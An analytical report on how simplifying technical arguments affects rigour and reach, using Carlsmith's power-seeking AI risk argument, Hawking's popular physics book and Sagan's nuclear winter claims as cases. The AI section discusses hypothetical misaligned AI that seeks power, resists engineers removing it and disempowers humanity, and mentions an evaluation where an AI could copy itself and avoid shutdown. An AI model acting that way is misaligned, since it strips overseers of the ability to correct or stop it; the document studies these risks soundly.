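# Simplifying technical AI risk arguments for non-specialist decision-makers: what is lost and what is gained

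## The arguments, the people who must act on them, and what simplifying changes

Some researchers think that advanced AI could escape human control and do lasting harm to humanity. They made the case in long technical texts full of definitions, footnotes and probabilities, which few people with power over AI will read. In this report, decision-makers are people who have authority over policy or spending but no training in AI, such as legislators, ministers, officials and company board members, along with their staff. Legislators in particular have little time and few staff to spare for the subject. Most decision-makers encounter the argument after someone has rewritten it as a popular book, a signed one-sentence statement, a graph, a story or a 45-minute briefing.

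Simplification means rewriting an argument for untrained readers. The argument usually loses some rigour, meaning how fully an author states premises, conditions, quantities and uncertainty so that a reader can check whether the conclusion follows. In return it gains reach, meaning how many people, and which people, read, remember and repeat the argument. The loss is hard to judge without an unsimplified version for comparison, and the literature on AI risk has a good one.

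### The argument at full length

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, focuses on AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also model the world well enough to represent how gaining power over people would help those plans.

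People in the field use "goal-directedness" to mean roughly planning towards an objective, which requires no feelings. For example, a chess engine that defends its pieces, lays traps and wins behaves as if it wanted to win. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) takes this example from a popular book on AI risk.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers intended. Carlsmith distinguishes it from breakdown, because a misaligned system works well at the wrong thing, like an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation. Plenty of misalignment would be survivable. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should serve. People in the other town may suffer badly, but humanity's future is safe because the system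 doesn't try to hack into more computers or stop engineers from taking it off the grid.

On this argument, power turns a local fault into a global one. Nearly any objective is easier to reach with more money, computing capacity and influence, and a guarantee of staying switched on, so a capable planner with a wrong objective has a reason to get these things and keep them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith points to a small example at OpenAI, where researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps around them because doing so helped them win.

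He uses these ideas to build six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability below is his confidence in a premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column gives the result if a writer drops that premise and multiplies the other five probabilities.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 8% |
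| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6% |
| Alignment is hard: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 13% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 8% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 13% |
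| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5% |

The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, is about 0.051, or 5%. Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", with good reason, since his low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he left the six figures unchanged, so their product is still about 5%.

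### Omission, substitution, compression

Suppose a writer short of space cuts the premise that alignment is hard, a tempting omission because that premise takes the longest to explain. The other five premises multiply to about 13%. Although the writer has made no claim about alignment, the omission turns a 40% chance into a certainty, because the later steps assume the premise is true. It is therefore a necessary premise, meaning that the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The size of the error depends on how uncertain the omitted premise was. Dropping the final premise, at 95%, would have changed the total by only a fraction of a percentage point. Dropping both of the 40% premises gives 32%, six times the original figure, even though four of the six premises remain.

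Shortening an argument does not have to do this. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument in three premises: such systems become feasible (65%), alignment is hard in the sense above (35%), and the misaligned systems that people deploy disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is still about 5%, because he merged premises and gave the merged ones probabilities that reflect the doubts about their parts.

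It isn't obvious that the argument should have six premises. Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. He also concedes that people hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so each added premise tends to lower the total. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland suspects that the report biases everyone towards low estimates by asking, in effect, whether humanity avoids catastrophe instead of whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If he is right, the full version is itself biased, and a simplified version that departs from its 5% is not necessarily less accurate.

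Substitution replaces a derivation with an analogy or a story. To explain why training might produce goals that nobody intended, the book that Kraus reviews uses the example of junk food. Evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, yet humans ended up craving ice cream and Doritos. Readers grasp this in seconds. Kraus replies that AI companies can pause the process, run clever tests and make changes, while evolution had no engineer to do this. The reply is fair, but readers have to think of it themselves, because an analogy doesn't specify how the two cases must be alike for it to hold.

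Compression reduces an argument to one number, curve or sentence. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith says he cut his own report to less than half its length, and he adds a three-paragraph summary for readers who want something even shorter. In the summary, he calls it "quite plausible" that alignment will be difficult, calls catastrophic deployment and failed correction "plausible", and puts the total risk at "greater than 10%". The summary isn't misleading, but readers can no longer redo the calculation or see which step is weakest.

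Even the short phrase "most goals give an AI a reason to seek power" combines several claims, which Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Power would help with many goals, but it does not follow that an agent with those goals will seek it, because agents care about several things at once. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught. An agent that does seek some power may also stop far short of disempowering humanity. It should not be surprising if an AI system is misaligned to some degree, such as by caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. The argument for catastrophe requires a system that wants something so much, or minds human disempowerment so little, that it would accept disempowering humanity to get what it wants.

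Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that moves through a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. Suppose the agent can enter either a room with several states to move between or a shutdown state that it can never leave. For any assignment of rewards to the states, at least as many of the possible reshufflings make the room the best choice as make shutdown the best choice. In that sense, staying on is the best choice under "most" reward functions.

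The sense is precise but narrower than it sounds, because it counts reshuffled rewards, whereas the worry is about the particular goals that training produces. Thorstad also considers replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless, connected states, which the agent again cannot leave and where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reshufflings favour going there. Either the danger has an easy fix, or the number of options is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do. This would not greatly trouble Carlsmith, who treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim and allows that training might produce planners that never consider seizing power. But these are caveats, which people usually cut first when they simplify an argument.

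### Where the experts part ways

A simplified version can also leave out that experts disagree and what they disagree about. The forecasting firm Good Judgment asked superforecasters, generalists with strong records at prediction, to assess the six premises. Carlsmith compares their answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters were more confident than he had been that the systems will be feasible (80%), that incentives will be strong (90%) and that alignment is hard (58%). They were much less confident about trillion-dollar damage (25%), about the disempowerment of humanity (5%) and about whether that would count as an existential catastrophe (40%). Their overall estimate was 1%.

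The superforecasters thought alignment was harder, but someone who saw only the two totals, 5% and 1%, would probably conclude the opposite. An automatic summary posted below the article listed alignment difficulty among the premises they had rated lower, and a reader pointed out the mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a similar disagreement. In 2023 the institute asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work together for eight weeks. Both groups gave a median probability of about 90% that powerful AI would exist by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

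Recorded conversations show much the same pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, with the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. For existential risk, the researchers paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the root of each conflict. Causal premises, about what leads to what, made up 40% of the roots but only 29% of the premises. Forecasts made up 26% of the roots and 11% of the premises. Claims about present facts made up 19% of the roots and 39% of the premises, and values were also a smaller share of the roots than of the premises.

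The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether failures would be recoverable, and about whether AI capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace or jump rapidly from below human level to far above it (a "fast takeoff").

In the models' analysis, 76% of the podcast guests' conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated. A journalist or adviser who works from what an expert said aloud may therefore be missing some of the disputed steps from the start, though podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts.

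Averages can also hide disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study (a survey in repeated rounds) of 272 experts. Their median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. A summary that gave only the median would be accurate but would omit the disagreement that matters most to an official deciding how much to spend on guarding against a rare disaster.

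### Understanding an argument and agreeing with it

Simplifying also has benefits. A sentence or a picture is easier to remember and repeat to a colleague than six conditional premises. A popular version also draws scrutiny from people outside the field. In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kraus examined the popular book and its online supplement and identified three questions they leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The first two questions concern the premises to which Carlsmith gave his lowest probabilities.

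Finding out whether ordinary readers understand a simplified argument is harder. Readers comprehend an argument if they can restate it and apply it to a new case, and they are persuaded if they agree with it or act on it. A legislator might vote for a bill after hearing that AI could end humanity, yet be unable to name a premise that would remove the danger if it were false. Most of the available evidence measures only persuasion, so the simplified argument would be counted as a success in this case.

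*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is typical in this respect. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, each of whom read one of four short texts, assigned at random. The texts ranged from a passage by the AI textbook author Stuart Russell to a WIRED news story that avoided existential risk. Field asked whether the experts found the text plausible and convincing, and compared their opinions before and after reading it, which barely changed. Field did not test what they had understood.

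Field did ask how familiar the experts were with ideas such as instrumental convergence, and those who were less familiar tended to worry less. Field infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the correlation between familiarity and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), the experts rated their own familiarity, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also made a small error in summarising the findings. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it.

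The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to measuring both. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the study and its worried participants 31, and by the end each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute even those shifts to the study's arguments. So unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot fully explain scepticism, at least among people who already hold a view. The sceptics tended to doubt that arguments with many logical steps are useful for forecasting, and explaining the steps more clearly would not remove that doubt. They were more willing to change their minds in response to a demonstration, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself and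 avoid shutdown.

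## A Brief History of Time and its removed equations

It is hard to say how much a popular version of the case for AI risk gets wrong, because experts still argue over the full case. Physics offers an easier comparison. In 1988 Stephen Hawking, who studied black holes and the origin of the universe, published *A Brief History of Time* for readers with no training in physics. The theory behind it is mathematical, but the book contains only one equation, Einstein's E = mc². The others are in the technical literature, so anyone can put them back and see what difference they make.

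### From typescript to airport bookstall

The famous warning about equations came from Simon Mitton, who ran science publishing at Cambridge University Press. According to the biography *Stephen Hawking* (White, 2002), Mitton found a sample of the book much too technical and compared popular publishing to selling baked beans, where bland flavours sell best. After Hawking edited the sample a little, Mitton leafed through it and said that "every equation will halve your sales", because people who flick through a book in a shop and see sums in it put it back on the shelf.

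White places this conversation in late 1982 or early 1983. Mitton's own article, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking: The book that made him a star*, also begins in 1982 and describes two drafts, but there the equations halve "the market". In a letter to Times Higher Education, Mitton dates the remark to 1986, which is probably a slip. Hawking (1998), in *Even briefer history of time*, recalls having a first draft by 1984 and looking for a publisher then. By 1986 he had long since signed with Bantam, an American mass-market house. Hawking's preface attributes the warning only to "someone". MacTutor's *Stephen Hawking Books*, a collection of review extracts, includes a 1990 review that attributes it to his editor, which would wrongly point to Peter Guzzardi, his editor at Bantam.

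Hawking wanted a large readership partly because he needed money for his daughter's education and his own nursing care. Cambridge offered an advance of £10,000, the biggest in its history. Bantam paid $250,000 for the United States and Canadian rights alone. Accounts differ on where the idea of selling the book at airports came from. Mitton remembers Hawking insisting on it, Hawking remembers telling his agent, and Guzzardi thinks he secured the deal by suggesting it.

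Guzzardi was not a scientist. When he didn't understand something he was editing, he sent Hawking remarks like "I'm sorry Professor Hawking, I just don't understand this!" and kept asking until he could follow the explanation. Hawking's agent, Al Zuckerman, guessed that Guzzardi wrote two or three pages of letters for every page of the book, mostly to make Hawking spell out steps he had skipped. Zuckerman had wanted to bring in a professional writer, but Hawking refused. In his own shorter account, Hawking also says that Guzzardi made him rewrite the draft in terms Guzzardi could understand.

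So a good deal of the simplifying consisted of adding things. People remember the deleted equations because they come with a memorable rule, but an equation-free draft that still skipped steps would have lost the same readers a few pages later. Hawking also tried to keep the mathematics for those who wanted it, in an appendix. Guzzardi vetoed that too. "It would terrify people!" he said. (Two later authors, writing about AI, put their extra detail in an online supplement, where a browser in a shop cannot see it.)

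Hardly anyone in publishing expected the book to sell so well. Guzzardi's successor at Bantam cut the first American printing to 40,000 copies, and the British arm printed 8,000, which sold out in a day. White counts 234 weeks on the Sunday Times bestseller list and Hawking 237, or about four and a half years. Mitton says "at least five". Mitton puts total sales at nearly 10 million, while Griffin (2018), in *Stephen Hawking's A Brief History of Time*, says more than 10 million in 20 years. A reviewer in 2006 repeated a claim of one copy for every 750 people on earth, which would have been about 8.7 million at the time. These figures are all rounded, but they agree well enough to use.

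### Does an equation halve the readership?

Nobody takes literally the rule that each equation halves a book's sales. Under the rule, ten more equations would have cut 10 million sales to about 9,800, 24 would have left less than one copy, and removing E = mc² would have doubled sales to 20 million. Mitton's own reasoning doesn't support the rule either. If browsers put a book back when they notice any equations at all, later equations should deter few buyers whom the first few hadn't already put off. The rule can't be tested on the book itself, because no edition with the equations left in was sold alongside it. Hawking seems to have enjoyed the formula as a joke. Griffin quotes Hawking's memoir, in which he recalls nearly cutting the last sentence, about knowing "the mind of God", and supposes that this might have halved the sales.

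The closest evidence concerns scientists reading other scientists' papers. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) examined all 649 papers published in 1998 by three leading journals in ecology and evolution. They compared the number of equations per page, counting only those set on their own lines, with how often other researchers had cited each paper by May 2011. The average paper had 0.43 equations per page and 45 citations. After adjusting for length and journal, they found 28% fewer citations for each additional equation per page in the main text.

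The drop came from readers who were not theorists. Fawcett and Higginson classified a citing paper as theoretical if its title or abstract used the word "model" in a theoretical sense, a rough test that was right for about 85% of a sample they checked by hand. Citations from non-theoretical papers fell by 35% for each additional equation per page. Citations from theoretical papers did not fall, and theoretical papers cited long, equation-heavy papers somewhat more. The overall pattern also held among the 247 papers with at least one equation, so it wasn't simply a difference between papers with and without mathematics.

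This effect is much smaller than the one in Mitton's rule. If each extra equation per page reduces citations by 28%, it takes about two extra equations on every page to halve them. In a ten-page article, that is 21 extra equations, and a single one reduces citations by about 3%.

Fawcett and Higginson also detected no effect on citations from equations in a printed appendix. Their best estimate was close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to a 52% rise for each additional appendix equation per page, so the data don't rule out a large penalty. The finding is weak evidence against Guzzardi's veto, both because of this uncertainty and because biologists who already have a reason to open a paper are a different audience from travellers choosing a book.

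The journal printed four letters in reply. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, reran the analysis and allowed the effect of equations to vary by journal. This version fitted the data better, and in The American Naturalist, which publishes more theory, citations rose with the density of equations. Gibbons also suggested that the overall pattern may arise because biologists are less interested in theory, which comes with equations. Citation counts can't separate the two explanations unless someone measures theoretical content separately from equations.

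Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, objected to treating citations as a sign of understanding. The paper that introduced BLAST, a tool for comparing genetic sequences, had 32,000 citations, yet biologists commonly misread BLAST's scores. The same objection applies to book sales. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, blamed readers and opposed moving equations to appendices, because authors would explain them less carefully there and reviewers would be less likely to check them.

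Fawcett and Higginson replied that they did not want equations removed. They told the blog Southern Fried Science that they wanted authors to add text explaining the assumptions, or to move the less fundamental equations to an appendix and explain them there. Guzzardi had asked Hawking for much the same kind of explanation.

A similar dispute followed in physics, where readers are trained in mathematics. Jonathan Kollmer and colleagues looked at 1,000 papers in Physical Review Letters in 2015 and found no relationship between equations and citations. Higginson and Fawcett replied in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* (2016) that Kollmer's group had relied on graphs without a statistical analysis, and that the same data did show a decline. Physics World's *Do physicists avoid reading papers with lots of equations?* (2016) puts the decline in citations at 6–8% for each additional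 equation per page. Kollmer was not persuaded, because a correlation doesn't reveal the cause. The physics blog Backreaction suggested another explanation, that specialised papers have more equations and fewer potential readers. Equations probably put some readers off, but nobody has isolated the effect, and every estimate of it is far smaller than a half.

### Smaller is hotter

Griffin points out that Hawking left out even the equation he had said he wanted on his gravestone. The stone over his ashes in Westminster Abbey bears his formula for the temperature of a black hole:

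T = ħc³ / (8πGMk)

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero, and M is the mass of the black hole. The other letters are constants of nature. The speed of light, c, comes from relativity, and G sets the strength of gravity. The constant ħ sets the scale of quantum effects, and k converts between energy and temperature. With M in kilograms, the formula is roughly T = 1.2 × 10²³ / M. The Sun's mass is about 2 × 10³⁰ kg, so a black hole of that mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K, or sixty billionths of a kelvin.

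In words, the formula becomes "smaller is hotter". This is true, and it keeps the surprising part, which is that a black hole has a temperature at all and heats up as it shrinks, but it leaves out how much hotter. According to the formula, a black hole with a tenth of the Sun's mass is ten times as hot as one with the Sun's full mass. The phrase would also be true if temperature varied inversely with the square of the mass, which would make the smaller hole a hundred times as hot, or with the square root, which would make it only about three times as hot.

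The statements that black holes evaporate and that smaller ones are hotter also leave out a threshold. Radiation left over from the early universe fills space at about 2.7 K, and a black hole loses energy overall only if it is hotter than its surroundings. Solving the temperature formula for mass at 2.7 K takes one division and gives about 4.5 × 10²² kg, roughly 60% of the Moon's mass. A heavier black hole absorbs more energy from this radiation than it emits. Someone who has heard only the two statements might suppose that a black hole made from a collapsed star is now slowly shrinking, when it is in fact growing.

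Removing the equation also hides the role of quantum theory. If ħ were zero, the temperature would be zero, because a black hole emits nothing without quantum effects. A reader of the equation can see in one line that the result needs quantum theory, relativity and gravity together, which takes paragraphs to explain in prose.

Hawking leaves out the formula for a black hole's temperature but gives readers a result in words. He writes that a black hole a few times heavier than the Sun would be a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, and explains that it would absorb more than it emits. For three solar masses, however, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻⁸ K, a fifth of the book's round figure. The difference doesn't affect his point, since both temperatures are far below the 2.7 K of the cosmic microwave background, but readers of the book have no way to notice the error.

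When Hawking dropped his formula, his conclusion stayed as true as before, whereas dropping one of Carlsmith's uncertain premises makes the conclusion stronger than the argument allows. But without the formula, readers couldn't check Hawking's conclusion or apply it to a new case. That loss may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know what physicists think, but not to anyone who has to build on the idea. Chitnis and Smith once described a model of malaria immunity entirely in analogies and later found that they couldn't turn it back into a formal description, which left it "essentially useless" for further research. Fernandes cites Richard Feynman's popular book on quantum electrodynamics, whose readers can understand the subject without mathematics but can't work in it.

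According to White, more than one physicist thought Hawking was wrong to mix established results with his own controversial speculations without telling lay readers which were which. That is a more serious loss of rigour than the missing equations, and it is easier to repair, because a phrase such as "most physicists accept" or "I suspect" is short and won't put readers off. Decision-makers would also miss this distinction more than the equations, because they need to know which steps of an argument are settled even if they never do the calculations.

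### Bought, read, understood

Many buyers of the book's 10 million copies may not have finished it. White quotes John Maddox, the editor of Nature, who in 1988 asked some twenty people in California about the book. All of them had heard of it and three owned it, but none had read it. The columnist Bernard Levin admitted he got no further than page 29. When a columnist in The Independent asked in 1991 why so many people had bought a book that so few could understand, one reader replied that their 17-year-old son, a physics student, had found it very easy and wanted more depth. Hawking's mother, Isobel, wrote that she had read to the end but didn't claim to understand it. She thought the difficulty lay in the ideas rather than the language.

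In The Wall Street Journal in 2014, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg tried to estimate how far readers get through books. He took the five passages that Kindle readers had highlighted most in each book, averaged their page numbers and divided by the book's length, reasoning that people who give up early leave no highlights near the end. *A Brief History of Time* scored 6.6%. Ellenberg called the measure the Hawking Index and offered it as entertainment, and it is weak evidence of how far people read. It measures where the popular quotations are, which in non-fiction is often near the start because authors state their main ideas in the opening chapters. Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch* scored 98.5%, which doesn't mean that nearly everyone finished it. The score for *A Brief History of Time* also reflects people who bought an electronic copy decades after the book was published in 1988.

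Hawking said in his defence that hundreds of people had written to him or stopped him in the street to ask detailed questions or point out mistakes, so they must have read at least part of the book. But these were the keenest readers, and millions of other copies could still have gone untouched. He also expected less of readers than his critics did. He wrote that anyone who understood everything in the book would be ready to start a PhD, and that it didn't matter too much if people couldn't follow all the arguments, because they could still get the flavour of the search.

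Hawking published a simpler version, *A Briefer History of Time*, with the physicist Leonard Mlodinow in 2005. It is some thirty pages shorter than the original. In *Pressed for Time?* (2006), a review for Times Higher Education, Tony Hey noted that the new book replaced the space-time diagrams with colour illustrations, dropped some of the hardest topics and still had E = mc² as its only equation. Hey thought it much less painful to read than the original but doubted the value of such a superficial survey. In 1988 Hawking had already removed all the equations he was willing to remove, so the need he saw for a simpler version suggests that equations had not been the main obstacle.

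### When a text is too easy

White also tells a story about the physicist Andrei Linde, who sat on a plane beside a businessman reading *A Brief History of Time*. The businessman said he couldn't put it down. Linde replied that he had found it heavy going in places and hadn't fully understood some parts. The businessman closed the book, smiled with compassion and offered to explain it to him.

Psychologists have studied something like the businessman's confidence under the name "easiness effect". *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) examines whether the way a text presents science affects how far lay readers rely on their own evaluation of it. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* (2016) describes a later, better-known experiment by Scharrer's group. The researchers gave 73 Germans without scientific training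 two health articles from popular magazines and two from magazines for experts, then asked how they would advise a friend with a related health problem. After reading the popular articles, participants trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to consult someone more knowledgeable. According to the British Psychological Society, they also agreed more with the claims, though they admitted that they weren't completely confident. The researchers' explanation is that jargon reminds readers that a subject is complicated, and easy texts lack that reminder.

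Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* was sceptical because the sample was small, the effect was moderate, and many findings in psychology have failed to replicate. Later work has largely answered the worry about replication. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), a review of the earlier experiments by researchers at the University of Cologne, reports that several research groups had found the effect, in subjects from medicine to climate policy, and among professional practitioners as well as students and the general public. The effect persisted when experimenters told readers that the topic was complex or that the source wasn't credible. Labels warning that fact-checkers disputed a text made people more doubtful, but the easy texts remained more persuasive than the hard ones.

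The Cologne researchers then tested it with video. They showed 179 university students from outside psychology four animated summaries of psychology studies, each about two minutes long. Some students heard the original scientific abstracts and others heard plain-language summaries. Those who heard the plain versions rated the studies as easier to understand and more credible, and felt more able to evaluate them. Some students in each group had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute film explaining the easiness effect and how to resist it, but the film made no difference.

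The students rated all these outcomes themselves, and nobody tested whether they had understood the studies. Their extra confidence may have been partly justified, since people who follow an explanation better can judge it better. The evidence is also mixed. In a 2011 experiment, lay readers found texts with references and details of method more credible than texts without them. In a 2021 experiment, readers of plain summaries were more interested in seeing the full article, the opposite of what the easiness effect predicts, although the Cologne group found no difference in interest.

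The exception that matters most for arguments about AI comes from a 2021 experiment, in which Scharrer and colleagues found the easiness effect only when a text agreed with what its readers already believed. If that holds for AI risk, a simple version of the argument will make legislators who already worry about AI more confident in their own judgement, and an equally simple rebuttal will do the same for those who don't.

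## Nuclear winter: a climate model presented to the public and to governments

Carl Sagan, the astronomer who presented the television series Cosmos, wanted governments to scrap most of their nuclear weapons, so misunderstanding his science could do more harm than misunderstanding Hawking's. He and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze the land across the Northern Hemisphere, even in summer. Their paper, *Nuclear winter*, appeared in Science on 23 December 1983 and is usually called TTAPS, after Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan. Sagan had already presented the findings in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers.

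### From burning cities to frozen fields

The idea of nuclear winter came partly from research by Sagan, Pollack and Toon on how a global dust storm cooled the surface of Mars. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would also produce huge amounts of smoke. The TTAPS group calculated how the smoke would affect temperatures. Their baseline scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT), with a fifth of it aimed at cities and industry.

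In *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review for Physics Today, Levi and Rothman calculate the amount of smoke by multiplying the area burned, the fuel that burns on each square metre, the share of that fuel that turns into fine smoke, and the share of the smoke that rain doesn't wash out at once. The last row of the table gives their own range for the result.

| | Inner cities | Outer cities | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|
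| Area burned (km²) | 12,000 | 228,000 | 500,000 |
| Fuel burned per m² | 100 kg | 15 kg | 5 kg |
| Share that becomes fine smoke | 2.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| Share left after rain | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Smoke (million tonnes) | 14 | 115 | 81 |
| Plausible range (million tonnes) | 0.6–57 | 3–228 | 0.5–33 |

The total is 210 million tonnes, or about 0.8 grams above each square metre of ground if spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere. The group assumed that each gram absorbs as much light as a black sheet of two square metres, which gives an "optical depth" of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is e^(−τ/cos θ), where τ is the optical depth and θ is the angle between the Sun and the vertical. With the Sun overhead, 20% gets through. Twice as much smoke would let through only 4%, so an error in any row of the table greatly changes the result. Soot also lets most infrared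 radiation escape, so the ground keeps losing heat while receiving little.

The group used a one-dimensional model to estimate how much the loss of sunlight would lower the temperature. The model represented the atmosphere as a single vertical column of air over a planet made entirely of land, with no winds to move the smoke sideways and no oceans to supply warmth. In the baseline case, the temperature fell by about 30°C in the first 20 days. The group estimated that oceans would make the drop about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts.

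The abstract in Science calls the results "necessarily imprecise", and plausible inputs allowed for either a catastrophe or almost no effect. Levi and Rothman thought the total smoke could be anywhere from 4 to 318 million tonnes. They also describe a three-dimensional model from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, in which as much smoke as the burning cities produced in the TTAPS scenario cooled the land beneath it by up to 30–35°C in July. A tenth as much smoke cooled a few spots by a few degrees.

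### The version in Parade

More than 10 million Americans received the issue of 30 October 1983, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Sagan's article in that issue, *Nuclear Winter* (1983), kept more of the science than critics sometimes acknowledge. He described the 5,000-megaton baseline, said that nobody knew how large a real war would be, and admitted that the group might have missed something that would make the effects milder.

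But he gave the temperature as −25°C everywhere except narrow strips of coast, with no range, and did not mention that the model lacked winds and oceans. Correcting for the oceans alone would not have changed his message. Assuming a starting temperature of about 15°C, the global average, −25°C is a drop of 40°C. A drop 30% smaller would end at −13°C, which would still kill the crops. Leaving out the range for the smoke was more serious, because the low end of that range would not have caused a nuclear winter.

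Sagan told policymakers more in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 1983), which explained that the model was one-dimensional and that air circulation might reduce the cooling by some 30%. He then ignored this correction to provide "a small margin of safety". He also ignored an effect that might have made the cold last longer. A margin of safety makes sense for a bridge, but a government that has to weigh the climate risk against the risk of weakening its deterrent needs the best estimate, since it can err in either direction.

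The claim about small wars lost the most when it was simplified. Sagan told Parade's readers that 100 megatons exploded over cities would bring cold and dark "almost as severe" as the 5,000-megaton war, and that the threshold for nuclear winter "is very low". The scenario assumed that all 1,000 warheads would fall on city centres, where fuel is densest. For this case the group also doubled the fuel loading and the share of urban land that counted as city centre, and more than doubled the share of fuel that became lasting smoke. Levi and Rothman found that these changes raised the smoke nearly tenfold, to 60% of the baseline amount.

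In a footnote to the Foreign Affairs essay, Sagan puts the threshold at about 100 million tonnes of smoke, released more or less at once. Sixty per cent of the baseline's smoke is well above that. Under the baseline's assumptions, the same attack would have produced roughly 14 million tonnes, far below the threshold. Sagan discloses part of the change in assumptions in a note under a table in the essay, but Parade's readers had no way to know of it. The war is also small only in megatons. Sagan's essay describes 100 burning city centres, and Levi and Rothman estimate that the burned area equals a tenth of the urban area of about 1,000 cities, which have more than 500 million inhabitants.

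The essay also gives the threshold in warheads, first as a few hundred explosions over cities (or 2,000 to 3,000 high-yield bursts on the ground) and later as "very roughly around 500 to 2,000 warheads". Sagan called this crude and said it applied only to the mix of weapons then in service, but much of his policy argument depends on it. He argued that a convincing first strike against land targets would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, enough to ruin the attacker's own climate even if nobody fired back, and that both superpowers should cut their arsenals to below the threshold. The direction of the argument is reasonable, but a count of warheads is a poor measure of how much smoke a war would produce, because that depends on what burns.

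Other people's summaries were even blunter. The abstract of the paper by Turco, Toon and colleagues in Science says that smoke and dust "may" cause subfreezing temperatures on land, but NASA's catalogue entry for the paper states that 100 megatons "would be sufficient" to cause months of subfreezing temperatures in summer.

### Publicity first, corrections later

Sagan's critics objected that the findings were publicized before the paper came out. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) describes the publicity around a Washington conference on the findings, which opened the day after the Parade article and nearly eight weeks before the paper was published. Almost 100 scientists had examined the work at a closed meeting in April. But when Sagan told Parade's readers that the overall conclusion "seems to be agreed upon", most scientists who might have disagreed couldn't yet look up the assumptions.

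A hostile blog post, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), quotes George Rathjens of MIT as calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" in his memory. Rathjens was among the many people Sagan had thanked for discussing or reviewing a draft of the Foreign Affairs essay. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in Nature in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity".

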